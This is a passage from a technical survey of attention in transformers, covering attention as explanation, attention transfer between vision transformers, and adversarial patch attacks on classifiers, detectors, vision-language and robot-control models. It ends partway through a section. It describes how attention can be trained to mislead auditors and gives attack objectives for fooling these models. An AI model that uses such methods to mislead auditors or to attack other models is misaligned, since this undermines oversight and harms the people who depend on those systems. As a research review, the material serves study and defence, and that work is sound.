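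However, on all four tasks, the adversarial models matched the original's F1 scores with substantially different attention (a mean Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.41 to 0.51). The differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had obtained by searching text by text, but they came from complete models that computed their own weights. The test with separate words doesn't show that these weights misrepresent how the adversary works, because a network that processes words separately cannot use content carried over from other words. A recurrent encoder can move the content of "waste" into the vector for "was", and a high weight on "was" would then accurately reflect what the adversary uses.

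Such adversaries may be harder to find for other tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce different attention on question answering or on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) raises the more practical concern that a developer could train a model so that its attention misleads an auditor. The model actually uses these misleading weights, so the objection to substituting weights after training does not apply. Suppose an auditor checks whether a hiring model attends to words that reveal an applicant's sex. The developer could penalise attention to those words while the encoder passes their content through the vectors of other words.

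### What carries over to vision transformers

The counting argument applies to image models too. A head in ViT-Base combines 197 value vectors into an output of 64 numbers. Keeping the output and the sum of the weights unchanged imposes at most 65 conditions, so the class token's weights can still change in at least 132 independent directions. A head's output therefore does not determine its attention map, even in a model with 1,000 categories. But Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies. If the keys are fixed, the class token's weights can change only through its query, which has 64 numbers, so no query could produce most of these alternative maps.

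Jain and Wallace's substitution test is harder to apply to vision transformers. They could hold the word vectors fixed because their model computed them before its only attention layer. In a vision transformer, the tokens can be held fixed this way only when the attention weights are replaced in the last layer. Changing the weights in layer 3, for example, also changes the tokens and the attention in all later layers.

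The suspected problem with token mixing is more serious in vision transformers, because every layer mixes the tokens again. The risk of deception should also apply to them, since the model can move information between patches before the layer that an auditor inspects. Even if attention weights were robust to accidental changes, a developer could still choose a training objective that makes them misleading.

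### Giving one model another model's attention

Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger counterpart of Wiegreffe and Pinter's borrowed-weights test for images. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, they asked how much of the benefit of pre-training comes from attention. Engineers normally fine-tune a pre-trained model, meaning they train all its weights further on the new task. Li and colleagues instead started a student model from random weights and gave it only the attention patterns of a pre-trained teacher.

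They did this in two ways. In Attention Copy, the teacher processes each image and the student uses the teacher's attention matrices in place of its own. The student learns everything else, including the value vectors and the feed-forward blocks. In Attention Distillation, the student computes its own attention, and an additional loss, the cross-entropy between the two sets of weights, penalises it for departing from the teacher's. After training, the student runs without the teacher.

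The teacher in the main experiment was a ViT-Large trained with the MAE method to reconstruct hidden parts of ImageNet photographs. The student learned to classify the same photographs.

| How the ViT-Large model learned | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| From scratch, with its own attention | 83.0% |
| Copying attention from an untrained teacher | 72.7% |
| Copying attention from the MAE teacher | 85.1% |
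| Copying attention from the fine-tuned MAE teacher | 85.6% |
| Distilling attention from the MAE teacher | 85.7% |
| Fine-tuning all weights of the MAE model | 85.7% |

Copying attention recovered 2.1 of the 2.7 points that pre-training adds, and distillation recovered all of them. The untrained teacher serves as a control, like Wiegreffe and Pinter's equal weights. Fixing the attention to its poor pattern lowered performance by over ten points, which shows that this task needs good attention.

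Li and colleagues found that the student's internal vectors differed from the teacher's about as much as those of a model trained from scratch, so the student did not simply reproduce the teacher's features. Averaging the predictions of the distilled and fine-tuned models raised accuracy to 86.3%, which suggests that they made partly different mistakes.

Attention from later layers was more useful than attention from early ones, and copying it from the last 15 of 24 layers gave nearly the full benefit. Copying only the queries and letting the student learn its own keys and values gave 85.6%, slightly more than copying the complete attention matrices. Li and colleagues suggest that copying only the queries leaves the student free to adapt its attention to classification.

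In one experiment, Li and colleagues averaged the teacher's attention before copying it to the student. This experiment is directly relevant to the averaged maps that researchers use as patch scores.

| Attention averaged over | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.1% |
| Layers | 82.7% |
| Heads | 82.2% |
| Query tokens | 79.9% |
| Images | 79.7% |

Averaging over heads or layers removed the whole advantage over training from scratch. The benefit of the teacher's attention therefore depended on differences between heads and layers, which a single averaged map discards. Such a map could still rank patches well, because a patch score only has to put the patches in order, while a student with averaged heads has to use the same weights in every head of a layer, which restricts its computation. Averaging over images also gave poor results, which shows that attention must depend on what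 is in the picture. The average patterns that Walmer and colleagues plotted over thousands of photographs don't show this dependence.

The benefit of transferring attention depended on the data and the teacher. On iNaturalist 2017, a set of plant and animal photographs, distilling attention from a teacher pre-trained on ImageNet gave 69.3% accuracy, against 75.9% for fine-tuning and 49.7% for training from scratch. With MoCo-v3 as the teacher, copying attention gave 82.5%, half a point less than training from scratch, and distillation gave 83.3%. Fine-tuning this teacher gave only 84.0%, so there was less to gain. Copying attention from FLIP, which learns from captioned images, gave 86.6%.

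Attention transfer is strong evidence that the paths between tokens matter for what a model can learn, but weaker evidence about the importance of individual patches. Each image supplied about 15 million attention weights, and the student learned features that suited them throughout its training. The experiment didn't test whether the patches with the most attention were the ones the student's predictions depended on.

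### The 2026 retest

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, repeated the test with 20 teachers from 11 model families. They used the standard ViT architecture for every student, trained each one for 20 epochs (passes through the data), and averaged the results over three random starting points.

The student did better than one trained from scratch when the teacher came from seven of the families (DeiT, DINO, MoCo-v3, MAE, iBOT, SigLIP2 and SAM), and worse when it came from the other four (DINOv2, DINOv2 with registers, CLIP and BEiTv2). The largest gain was 13.9 points with DeiT-Tiny, and the largest loss was 5.1 points with the Base version of DINOv2 with registers, both under Attention Copy.

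The gains look much larger than in the 2024 experiment partly because training was short. After 20 epochs, the Small student trained from scratch reached only 63.1%, which left more room for improvement. But the same split between successes and failures appeared when Qin and colleagues trained a subset of students for 100 epochs. It also appeared on three versions of iNaturalist and on four altered or newly collected versions of the ImageNet test.

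They traced the failures to parts of the teacher that the standard student lacks. DINOv2 has LayerScale, a set of learned factors that scale each block's output before the model adds it to the token. CLIP normalises the tokens before the first layer. BEiTv2 has LayerScale and a relative position bias, which adds a learned number to each attention logit based on the distance and direction between two patches.

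Qin and colleagues added the missing parts to the student and gave them random starting values. The table shows the gain or loss in accuracy points compared with a student of the same architecture trained from scratch.

| Teacher | Standard student: copy | Standard student: distillation | With teacher's components: copy | With teacher's components: distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Small | +12.2 | +12.4 | – | – |
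| DINOv2-Small | −3.2 | −1.5 | +13.7 | +10.2 |
| BEiTv2-Base | −4.5 | −1.7 | +17.9 | +10.2 |

Without a teacher, the additional parts lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 3.0 points, so the lower baseline explains only a small part of the improvement. For BEiTv2, adding only one of its two components reduced the loss but did not produce a gain. The evidence for architectural mismatch is good because the failure disappeared when Qin and colleagues changed the architecture.

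It is less clear how a standard student fails. With distillation, its attention matched the teacher's almost perfectly in the early layers but diverged sharply in the last three. Not requiring a match in those three layers did not restore the benefit, and enforcing the match there more strongly made the result worse. A student with the teacher's components matched the teacher's attention in every layer.

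The two studies also seem to mean different things by Attention Copy. Li and colleagues copied the attention matrices that the teacher computed for each image. Qin and colleagues describe copying and freezing the teacher's projection weights, which produce queries, keys and values. A student that applies those weights to its own tokens will generally compute different attention from the teacher. But Qin and colleagues also state elsewhere that the copied maps are the teacher's "by construction", which would follow only if the student received the maps themselves. The distillation results are easier to compare with those of the 2024 study, and they show the same four failures with smaller losses.

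The retest also compared each teacher's usefulness with how well its attention outlines objects. Qin and colleagues turned each teacher's last-layer attention into boxes and measured their overlap with annotated objects in 2,000 ImageNet photographs. DINO-Base scored 79.9%, DINOv2-Base 69.8%, CLIP-Base 68.9% and DeiT-Base 51.6%. DeiT was a successful teacher despite having the lowest score, while DINOv2 and CLIP failed with higher scores. Adding BEiTv2's components to its student lowered the overlap from 68.2% to 51.6% but turned a loss of accuracy into a gain. Whether an attention map looks right to a person is therefore a poor guide to whether another network can use that attention.

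Attention is only part of what is valuable in a pre-trained model. Qin and colleagues started a student with either the teacher's feed-forward weights or its attention weights, then trained all the student's weights. With DeiT-Small, the feed-forward weights raised accuracy by 11.7 points and the attention weights raised it by 5.7. With DINOv2-Small, the feed-forward weights raised accuracy by 3.9 points, but the attention weights lowered it by 1.6.

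### Suppressing one token at a time

Attention transfer trains a new model around the altered weights, but one can also edit an existing model's attention while it processes a single image to find out what the model relies on. *ATMAN* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) does this for models that generate text from text or images. Its method, AtMan, reduces the attention logits of one input token in all layers and heads and measures how much the model's loss on a chosen answer rises. A large increase means that the answer depended on attention to that token. In the paper's example, the chosen continuation of "Ben likes to eat burgers and" is "fries", and suppressing "burgers" raises the loss most.

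AtMan multiplies the token's logits by 1 − f, with f = 0.9 in the experiments, so each logit keeps a tenth of its value. Deiseroth and colleagues found that masking the token completely gave worse explanations.

Because several patches can share information, AtMan also suppresses tokens whose embeddings are similar to the chosen token's. It multiplies the logits of each token with a cosine similarity s of at least 0.7 by 1 − 0.9s, so a token with a similarity of 1 keeps 10% of its logit and one with a similarity of 0.7 keeps 37%.

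The effect of multiplying a logit depends on its sign and size, although softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and so do logits of 0, −1 and −2. Multiplying the first logit by 0.1 lowers that token's weight to 0.247 in the first set and leaves it unchanged in the second. Multiplying the last logit of the second set by 0.1 raises its token's weight from 0.090 to 0.374. Scaling down a logit to suppress a token can therefore increase attention to that token if the logit is negative. Subtracting a fixed amount would avoid this, since the token always loses attention under the redistribution formula.

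Deiseroth and colleagues tested AtMan on 27,871 photographs from OpenImages with MAGMA, a language model that receives image tokens from a CLIP encoder. They asked the model to complete "This is a picture of" and compared the resulting maps with annotated object outlines. AtMan's mean average precision was 65.5%, versus 58.3% for Chefer and colleagues' gradient-based method and 55.2% for Grad-CAM. AtMan reached 64.6% when applied to the image encoder of another model, BLIP.

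These margins are modest because the labelled objects covered 56% of the image on average, so even randomly chosen patches would often fall on one. The test also measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, although the scores come from intervening in the model.

AtMan needs one run of the model for every token it tests, but no gradients. In a test with 144 image tokens, it took one to three seconds of computing time, about ten times as long as the gradient-based method, but used much less memory. The lower memory use allowed Deiseroth and colleagues to apply it to a model with 30 billion parameters.

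### Steering attention with a learned marker

Changing the image can also redirect a model's attention. Earlier researchers had found that drawing a red circle around part of a picture makes CLIP focus on it, perhaps because its training data contained such circles. In *Learning Visual Prompts for Guiding the Attention of Vision Transformers*, Rezaei, Jalili Sabet and colleagues (2024) used an algorithm to design the marker, training its pixels while keeping the vision transformer's weights fixed.

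In each step, the algorithm places the marker at a random position in a photograph and computes the class token's last-layer attention, averaged over heads. The loss is the KL divergence between this attention map and a target map, which is a Gaussian centred on the marker. The algorithm uses the gradient of this loss to change the marker. A small neural network generates the marker's pixels, which makes the optimisation easier. The training needs no labels, and the finished marker works on new photographs and at any position.

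The best marker for the larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, was a red circle, as people had guessed. Different patterns worked best for other models, and in DeiT and DINOv2 a plain red circle attracted far less attention than the markers trained for those models.

Rezaei and colleagues then tested whether the markers helped the models identify the marked part or object. In the first task, they marked a bird's body part in photographs from the CUB dataset, and the model had to choose the part's name from 15 options. In the second, RefCOCO, the model had to match a description to the right object. They compared the marker with cropping the image to the region and with blurring everything else. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and the last three columns show results for RefCOCO's first test set.

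| Method | CUB: CLIP-B/32 | CUB: CLIP-L/14 | CUB: SigLIP | RefCOCO: CLIP-B/32 | RefCOCO: CLIP-L/14 | RefCOCO: SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned circle | 11.4 | 29.7 | 30.8 | 37.7 | 49.5 | 43.7 |
| Cropping | 15.6 | 18.5 | 19.6 | 56.6 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| Blurring the rest | 7.4 | 11.0 | 13.1 | 39.6 | 42.5 | 42.9 |
| Random region | 8.2 | – | – | 36.9 | – | – |

The marker was clearly the best method for naming body parts in two of the three models. Cropping removes the rest of the bird, which the model may need to tell a wing from a back. For whole objects, which are easier to recognise without their surroundings, cropping worked better than the marker in every model. In CLIP-B/32, the marker barely improved on a random region.

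The results don't isolate the effect of attention, because the marker also changes the pixels. CLIP may have learned from captions that a circle points to the subject, so the circle could affect the answer as a symbol as well as by attracting attention. The results also depended heavily on the marker's shape. Hollow circles reached about 30% on CUB with CLIP-L/14, hollow squares about 20%, and the best filled square 17.4%. Filled squares hide the body part the model is supposed to name, so a marker can draw attention to a place while making it harder to recognise what is there.

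Rezaei and colleagues' circle attracts attention and helps the model name the part inside it. The high-norm tokens that Jiang and colleagues placed on text also attract attention, but they almost stopped the text from influencing the answer. When a patch receives more attention, the model may therefore use its content either more or less, depending on what the token contains when the model attends to it.

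## Attacks in which one small patch draws the attention

Attackers can train part of an image to attract attention, as Rezaei and colleagues did with their markers, but with the aim of making the model fail. Patch-Fool (Fu and colleagues, 2022) and Attention-Fool (Lovisotto and colleagues, 2022) train the pixels of a single small region so that it causes an error and also draws attention from the other patches. Their results help answer whether the patch with the most attention is the best one to overwrite, and whether models fail because their attention has moved.

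The 2022 scores come from image classifiers and object detectors that were current at the time, so comparisons within each study are more useful today than the absolute figures.

### Choosing the patch by attention

Several earlier studies had found vision transformers harder to fool than CNNs of similar size. Fu and colleagues confirmed this for faint changes spread over the whole image. Under one attack of this kind, DeiT-Small classified 53.7% of images correctly, compared with 35.0% for the CNN ResNet-50. Another attack left DeiT-Small's attention maps almost unchanged. Fu and colleagues suspected that attackers had been altering the wrong unit of the input. Attacks on language models often replace a whole word, so they designed Patch-Fool to replace a whole patch.

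Patch-Fool chooses the patch that receives the most attention in layer 5. Fu and colleagues preferred an early layer, where attention has mixed the tokens less. They compared this patch with a random one and with the one whose pixels have the largest average gradient. In all three cases they optimized the patch's pixels only to cause an error. The table gives robust accuracy on 2,500 ImageNet images with one patch overwritten.

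| Model | Random patch | Largest gradients | Most attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 5.21% | 6.49% | 4.01% |
| DeiT-Small | 7.41% | 11.70% | 6.25% |
| DeiT-Base | 24.76% | 24.67% | 22.12% |
| ResNet-50 | 31.57% | 24.00% | – |
| ResNet-152 | 32.09% | 22.64% | – |

Choosing the patch by attention lowered robust accuracy by only 1.2 to 2.6 points compared with choosing it at random. DeiT-Base classifies 81.9% of unaltered images correctly, so attacking a random patch accounts for 57 of the 60 points lost. The remaining difference is hard to distinguish from noise. With 2,500 images, an accuracy near 22% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and a second table in the paper gives 21.03% instead of 22.12% for what appears to be the same setting. Choosing by attention in layers 1 to 6 gave accuracies between 21.0% and 24.0%, so the choice of layer mattered about as much as choosing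 by attention instead of at random.

The benefit may be small partly because the attack erases the content that the score measured. Overwriting the square gives it a new key, so the old attention score is a poor guide to how much attention the new content will receive. The score can still indicate how much the model loses when the original content disappears.

### Training the patch to draw attention

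Patch-Fool also trains the new content to attract attention. The attacker maximises

J = J_error + α Σₗ J_attention(l),

where J_error is the classification loss, J_attention(l) is the attention that the patch receives in layer l, and α sets the balance between them. Fu and colleagues compared three versions on DeiT-Base.

| What the attack maximises | One patch | Two patches |
|---|---|---|
| Error only | 22.12% | 1.32% |
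| Error and attention, simply added | 63.46% | 16.11% |
| Error and attention, with conflicts removed | 18.95% | 1.00% |

Simply adding the attention term made the attack much weaker. The third version checks whether the two gradients conflict, meaning that a step which raises attention would lower the error. If they do, it removes the conflicting part of the attention gradient. For example, if the error gradient is (1, 0) and the attention gradient is (−1, 2), their sum is (0, 2), which raises attention but does not raise the error. Removing the conflicting part changes the attention gradient to (0, 2), and the sum becomes (1, 2), which raises both.

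Fu and colleagues attribute the result of 63.46% to poor convergence. The comparison does not include the share of attention that each version captured, so the added losses may have drawn attention to the patch without increasing errors, or they may have failed at both. In either case, the pixels that attract the most attention do not necessarily cause the most errors. Even the best version gained only 3.17 points over training for error alone.

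### Why ordinary gradients mostly ignore attention

Lovisotto and colleagues suggest a reason ordinary attacks do not exploit attention more. Changing the pixels alters a head's output AV through both the attention weights A and the value vectors V, so by the product rule the gradient is the sum of an attention term and a value term.

They measured the ratio of the attention term to the value term in ViT, DeiT and DETR. In the first six layers of the ViT and DeiT models, the median ratio was between 0.03 and 0.08, so the attention term was typically about 20 times smaller. An attack that follows the gradient therefore mostly changes what tokens contain and treats the attention weights as nearly fixed. The imbalance was weaker in the last layer, where the ratio was between 0.10 and 0.47, depending on the model.

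This is largely due to the softmax, because a small rise in a logit barely changes a weight that is close to zero. The rate of change of a weight a with respect to its logit is a(1 − a), or about 0.01 when a is 0.01. To raise a weight from 0.01 to 0.90, an attacker must increase the logit by about 6.8. Extrapolating from the initial gradient gives an increase of only 0.07 in the weight, but the actual increase is 0.89, so the gradient greatly understates the effect of a large change in the logit.

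Patch-Fool's attention term has the same weakness because it uses the weights after the softmax. Attention-Fool instead maximises the logits. For one head, its loss is the average match between all n queries and the key of the attacked patch p:

L = (1/n) Σⱼ zⱼₚ,

where zⱼₚ is the logit for query j and key p. The reward for raising a logit is now the same whether the patch has 1% or 50% of the attention. The attack combines the losses of all heads and layers with a smooth version of the maximum, so capturing a few heads completely counts for more than gaining slightly in many. For models with a class token, a second version counts only the class token's query.

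The gradient argument is limited because a median describes the typical entry, and a few heads with sensitive attention could still matter a great deal. The ratio also describes only one small step, whereas an attack takes many and may gradually reach a region where the attention gradient is larger.

### How one key can attract every query

A single key can capture a whole head only if it matches nearly all the queries, which is easy when the queries point in similar directions. Lovisotto and colleagues plotted the queries and keys of individual heads and found that the queries formed one cluster and the keys a separate one. A successful adversarial patch moves its key out of the key cluster and towards the queries. The plots for the classifiers show heads in which attention changed strongly, so they illustrate the mechanism but do not establish how common it is.

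For example, if three queries are (3, 1), (3, −1) and (4, 0), and three keys are all (−1, 0), each key receives a third of every query's attention. If one key moves to (1, 0), then, ignoring the division by √d, its weight rises above 0.99 for all three queries. But if one of the queries were (−3, 0), the same move would reduce that query's attention to the key from 0.33 to about 0.001. So when queries point in many directions, moving a key towards some of them also moves it away from others.

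Lovisotto and colleagues studied how far one token in an artificial attention layer with random inputs must change before at least 95% of the queries give it at least 99% of their attention. A smaller change was enough when the average input was further from zero, when the query and key weights were larger, and when the vectors had more dimensions. The average matters because the layer multiplied its inputs by −w to produce queries and by w to produce keys. If each input has mean μ and standard deviation 1, the centres of the query and key clusters are 2wμ apart in every dimension, and each cluster has a spread of w. Relative to that spread, the separation is 2μ, so it grows with the mean but not with the weights.

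Trained models seem to meet these conditions. In the first layer, the largest singular value of the combined query and key matrix (the most the matrix can stretch a vector) was 0.8 in an untrained Base model, 61 in the trained ViT-Base, and 175 in DeiT-Base. DeiT-Base had a larger value than ViT-Base in all six layers measured but withstood the attack much better, so this measure does not predict which model is easier to attack.

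### Results on image classifiers

Lovisotto and colleagues overwrote a square in the top left corner of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows robust accuracy for attacks with and without momentum, a technique in which each step keeps part of the direction of earlier steps. Momentum improves the attacker's search but is not designed to redirect attention.

| Attack | ViT-Base | DeiT-Tiny | DeiT-Base |
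|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 69.4% | 82.0% |
| Error only | 13.5% | 19.8% | 36.0% |
| Error and the class token's attention | 2.6% | 11.7% | 33.7% |
| Error only, with momentum | 3.1% | 1.5% | 16.8% |
| Error and the class token's attention, with momentum | 0.1% | 0.0% | 13.1% |

On ViT-Base, the attention loss removed most of the accuracy that the ordinary attack had left. On DeiT-Base, it lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points more than the ordinary attack. Momentum alone was nearly as effective as the attention loss on ViT-Base and far more effective on both DeiT models. Much of the ordinary attack's weakness therefore came from its search, which an attacker could improve without including attention in the objective. The better search may still have found patches that draw attention, since accuracy figures do not show how the patches work.

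The Patch-Fool loss did worse than the ordinary attack in this comparison, leaving accuracy at 17.5% on ViT-Base and 52.9% on DeiT-Base. Lovisotto and colleagues take this as confirmation that an attack should not use the weights after the softmax. But they changed the optimiser, did not choose the patch by attention, and do not say whether they kept the step that removes conflicts between gradients. The DeiT-Base result is closer to the 63.46% that Fu and colleagues obtained by simply adding the losses than to their best result of 18.95%, so omitting this step may explain part of the difference.

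Drawing attention to the patch can also weaken the attack. When Lovisotto and colleagues aimed the loss at a single layer of ViT-Base, robust accuracy was 0.0% for layer 1 but 39.1% for layer 2, compared with 3.1% for the momentum attack with no attention term. On DeiT-Base, aiming at layer 2 left robust accuracy at 56.1%, compared with 16.8% for the momentum attack. The layer where the patch draws attention evidently matters, and averaging attention across layers would hide this. Some patches caused errors even though the last layer's attention map had barely changed, so an ordinary heat map of that layer would not have revealed them.

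The attention loss helped most when any wrong answer counted as a success. Lovisotto and colleagues also tested targeted attacks, which try to make the model predict a chosen wrong category. On ViT-Base, adding the attention loss reduced the success rate of these attacks from 30.0% to 19.5% without momentum and raised it only from 42.7% to 43.6% with momentum. The reason may be that drawing attention away from the object can suppress the correct answer, but producing a chosen answer also requires suitable content in the patch. The evidence for this explanation is limited because the experiment used only one target category and the two losses may need a different balance in targeted attacks.

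### When capturing attention is enough

The strongest evidence that a change in attention can cause failure comes from attacks on DETR. Lovisotto and colleagues placed a patch near one corner of the image and tried to make the model treat objects elsewhere as background. One version of the attack maximised only the attention a single token received in the first transformer layer, with no term for the model's output. The table gives mean average precision, which measures how accurately the model finds and labels objects, on 100 photographs. The CNN in front of the transformer was either ResNet-50 or the deeper ResNet-101.

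| CNN and patch width | No attack | Output loss only | Attention loss only | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, 64 pixels | 54.41 | 31.76 | 2.05 | 2.07 |
| ResNet-101, 48 pixels | 54.41 | 37.89 | 12.85 | 9.80 |
| ResNet-50, 64 pixels | 53.00 | 34.91 | 29.52 | 21.03 |
| ResNet-50, 48 pixels | 53.00 | 42.08 | 42.19 | 34.88 |

With ResNet-101 and the larger patch, an attack that targeted only attention almost eliminated detection, although the patch covered less than 0.64% of the image. The evaluation excluded boxes that mostly overlapped the patch, so the result was not due to the patch covering objects. With ResNet-50 and the smaller patch, the attention loss alone did no better than the output loss. Both results come from the same kind of transformer, so the CNN's features must strongly affect whether capturing attention is enough.

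In a follow-up test, Lovisotto and colleagues replaced the targeted token with its version from the unaltered image. With ResNet-101 and the 64-pixel patch, this restored precision to 50.71 under the attack that used only the attention loss, so that attack depended almost entirely on one token among at least 625. Under the attack that used only the output loss, precision rose to just 33.35. That attack therefore did most of its damage through other tokens, which the CNN had also computed partly from the patch's pixels.

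Replacing the token restores both its ordinary content and its ordinary key, so the test does not separate two possible causes of failure. Suppose the patch's share of attention rises from 1% to 99%. Every other token then keeps only about 1% of its former weight, and the model may miss objects because information about them no longer spreads. All tokens also receive nearly the same content from the patch, which may mislead the model. Restoring only the value vector or only the key could distinguish these causes. High-norm tokens draw much attention even in models that classify correctly, so the content of the patch's token probably matters as well as its share of attention.

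Moving attention can therefore be enough to make a model fail, at least in combination with the content the patch passes on. The classifier results show that an attack can do severe damage without targeting attention, but they don't show how much of that damage still occurs through attention.

### Patch placement and the comparison with CNNs

Lovisotto and colleagues found every ViT and DeiT model less robust than ResNet-50 when the patch was in the top left corner, a position that favours the CNN. When they moved the patch to the centre, ResNet-50's robust accuracy fell from 49.0% to 31.1%. Under the momentum attack on the class token's attention, the same move changed ViT-Base's robust accuracy only from 0.1% to 0.2% and DeiT-Base's from 13.1% to 11.7%. The transformers' robustness thus depends less on where the patch is, which is consistent with attention being able to connect distant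 patches in a single layer.

The ranking of models also depends on image resolution. A DeiT-Base model for 384 by 384 pixel images kept 45.9% of its answers correct with the patch in the centre, well above ResNet-50. But a 16 by 16 pixel patch covers only 0.17% of the larger image, against 0.5% of the standard one, so this comparison favours the transformer.

For CNNs, Fu and colleagues used gradients to choose the patch, which lowered robust accuracy by more than seven points compared with a random patch. ResNet-152 then scored 22.64%, almost the same as DeiT-Base at 22.12%. DeiT-Small was still clearly less robust than ResNet-50, at 6.25% against 24.00%, although the attack in this comparison trained the pixels only to cause errors. The gap was even wider with a random patch. The smaller transformers were therefore vulnerable to a patch that was neither placed using attention nor trained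 to attract it.

The comparison also depends on how concentrated and how strong the changes are. Fu and colleagues allowed the attacker to alter 0.5% of all pixels and varied how many patches these pixels could lie in. With all of them in one patch, DeiT-Small's accuracy was 7.89% and ResNet-50's was 24.00%. With the pixels free to lie anywhere in the image, DeiT-Small's accuracy was 3.57% and ResNet-50's only 0.16%. When each pixel in one patch could change by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, DeiT-Small scored 66.83% and ResNet-50 scored 51.16%, but at 128/255 DeiT-Small scored 14.50% and ResNet-50 scored 24.64%. It would therefore be misleading to say that transformers are generally more or less robust than CNNs, although in these tests transformers were weak against strong changes packed into one patch.

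### Deformable attention

Attention-Fool relies on a direct comparison between every query and every key. Deformable attention, which makes detectors faster, has no such comparison. Each querying token uses its own features to predict a few locations, for example four, and an attention weight for each. For one head, the output is

Σₖ aₖ v(p + Δpₖ),

where p is the token's reference point, Δpₖ is a predicted offset from it, aₖ is the attention weight and v gives the content at that location. The model computes both Δpₖ and aₖ from the querying token. Changing a patch's key therefore cannot attract attention from distant tokens. The attacker has to change the querying tokens so that their offsets, or "pointers", lead somewhere else.

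In *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches* (2023), Alam, Alouani and colleagues tested an attack based mainly on Attention-Fool, with elements of Patch-Fool, against a deformable version of DETR. The attack did not reduce detection effectively, even with larger patches. They then designed attacks on the pointers, which differ in where they direct the pointers and whether they also maximise the model's error.

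Two of the attacks use no information about the correct answers. One moves the pointers towards a chosen location and the other moves them away from it, and both increase the associated attention scores. Alam and colleagues found that both could severely reduce detection if the patches were large or numerous enough. The outward attack does not require attention to gather on the adversarial patch, so its success suggests that disturbing where the model gets its information can be enough to reduce detection.

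The other two attacks add the model's error to the objective. In the standalone version, one patch both attracts the pointers and contains the misleading content. In the collaborative version, a source patch redirects the pointers to a target patch, whose pixels the attacker trains to cause errors. Both attacks reduced average precision to zero with smaller patches than the pointer attacks needed. All the patches in this comparison covered less than 0.4% of the image. An attention map under the collaborative attack would highlight the target patch, even though the source patch had moved the attention there.

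When the collaborative attack had a single target patch, adding source patches made it more effective. This would be expected if redirecting attention contributes to the damage, but each source patch also changes the image and could do some harm directly. The attacks were less effective on models with more attention layers. Alam and colleagues tested them on only 40 images per dataset, so the exact success rates are uncertain.

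They also attacked a system that combines seven cameras to locate pedestrians. Tokens from one camera can point to locations in the others, so patches visible to only some cameras affected the combined result. Changing 0.1% of the total picture area reduced the system's detection score to zero. The collaborative attack succeeded even when the source and target patches appeared in different camera views.

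### Attention in robot-control models

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Attacks from 2025 and 2026 on these models show how attention can change when the attacker has another goal.

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained patches to change the image encoder's output and its similarity to the words of the instruction. Their objective contains no attention term. On simulated tasks, the trained patches raised OpenVLA's average failure rate from 25% to 100%, while a patch of random noise raised it to 47%. The patch covered about 5% of the image, roughly ten times the share of a single square in Patch-Fool. The average failure rate of a second model, π₀, rose less, from 15% to 46%.

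Xu and colleagues also mapped OpenVLA's attention from sampled words to the image. Without an attack, the words' first-layer attention fell on the robot arm and other prominent objects. The adversarial patches had come to look somewhat like robot arms. Xu and colleagues suggest that the image encoder has overfitted to the arm because it appears in almost every training image. If so, a patch that resembles an arm could attract attention without being trained to, but the failure rates do not test this.

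In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) measured such a shift in π₀, which produces a movement by refining random noise in ten steps. They trained a patch to disturb only the first step and placed it over the gripper in the wrist camera's view. The patch made the robot fail in 99.8% of the tasks it could otherwise solve, compared with 3.7% for a random patch.

In one task, the robot had to pick up a black bowl. Tae and Lee extracted the attention from the word "bowl" to the 256 image tokens of the wrist camera and averaged it over heads and layers. If attention were spread evenly, the region covered by the patch would receive 3.5%. It received 1.7% without the patch and 28% to 33% in the first three steps of the run with the patch.

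This is a large shift for a patch that wasn't trained to attract attention. It fits the possibility that the momentum attack on ViT-Base also drew attention as a by-product. But about 70% of the word's attention to this camera's view remained outside the patch, and averaging over heads and layers could hide heads that attended almost only to the patch. The measurement also comes from one failed run of one task. Tae and Lee don't report the attention to the random patch, so it is unclear whether any unfamiliar object over the gripper would attract a similar share.

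In five runs with the patch, the gripper closed after about 4 control steps on average, compared with about 46 in successful runs, and the arm's closest distance to the object averaged 18.6 cm. The robot may have failed because the model attended to the patch instead of the bowl. But the patch's content could also have made the gripper appear to be holding something already, causing it to close early. Capping the attention that the patch receives during a run could distinguish these explanations by showing whether the gripper still closes too soon.

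## Attacks that shift attention across the image, and attacks that ignore it

An adversarial patch draws attention to one place and is usually visible to a person. Faint changes across the whole image can also shift attention, because they alter the queries and keys of many tokens at once. Some attacks use an attention map to choose where changes will do the most harm, and others try to move attention away from a chosen region. A transfer attack from 2021, by contrast, worked better when it ignored how attention would change.

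### Weighting tokens by attention

*PA-Attack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attacks vision-language models through their image encoders. Many of these models use the same encoder, often CLIP's, so an attacker who knows only the encoder can alter an image to harm the whole model's performance, whatever the question. Changing each pixel by at most 2/255 of the brightness range lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's captioning score on COCO, a set of everyday photographs, from 115.5 to 6.1. Its accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about images, fell from 74.5% to 33.9%.

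The attack pushes the encoder's output tokens away from their original values and towards the average features of dissimilar images. It weights each token by the class token's attention to it in a middle layer, averaged over heads.

Mei and colleagues justify this choice with a test in which they masked a growing share of the image tokens and measured the model's performance. The model still performed fairly well with half of the tokens masked, and it did better when they kept the tokens with the most attention than when they kept random ones. On unaltered images, attention is therefore some guide to which tokens matter for the language model's performance.

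The attack turns attention into weights by multiplying each token's attention by 20 and applying a softmax. A token with 10% of the attention counts e² ≈ 7.4 times as much as a token with almost none, but a token with 1% counts only 1.2 times as much. With hundreds of tokens, most receive well under 1%, so the weights are nearly equal apart from a few peaks. Some of these peaks may be high-norm tokens.

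The table shows how much of LLaVA's original score the attack removed, in percent, with changes of up to 4/255.

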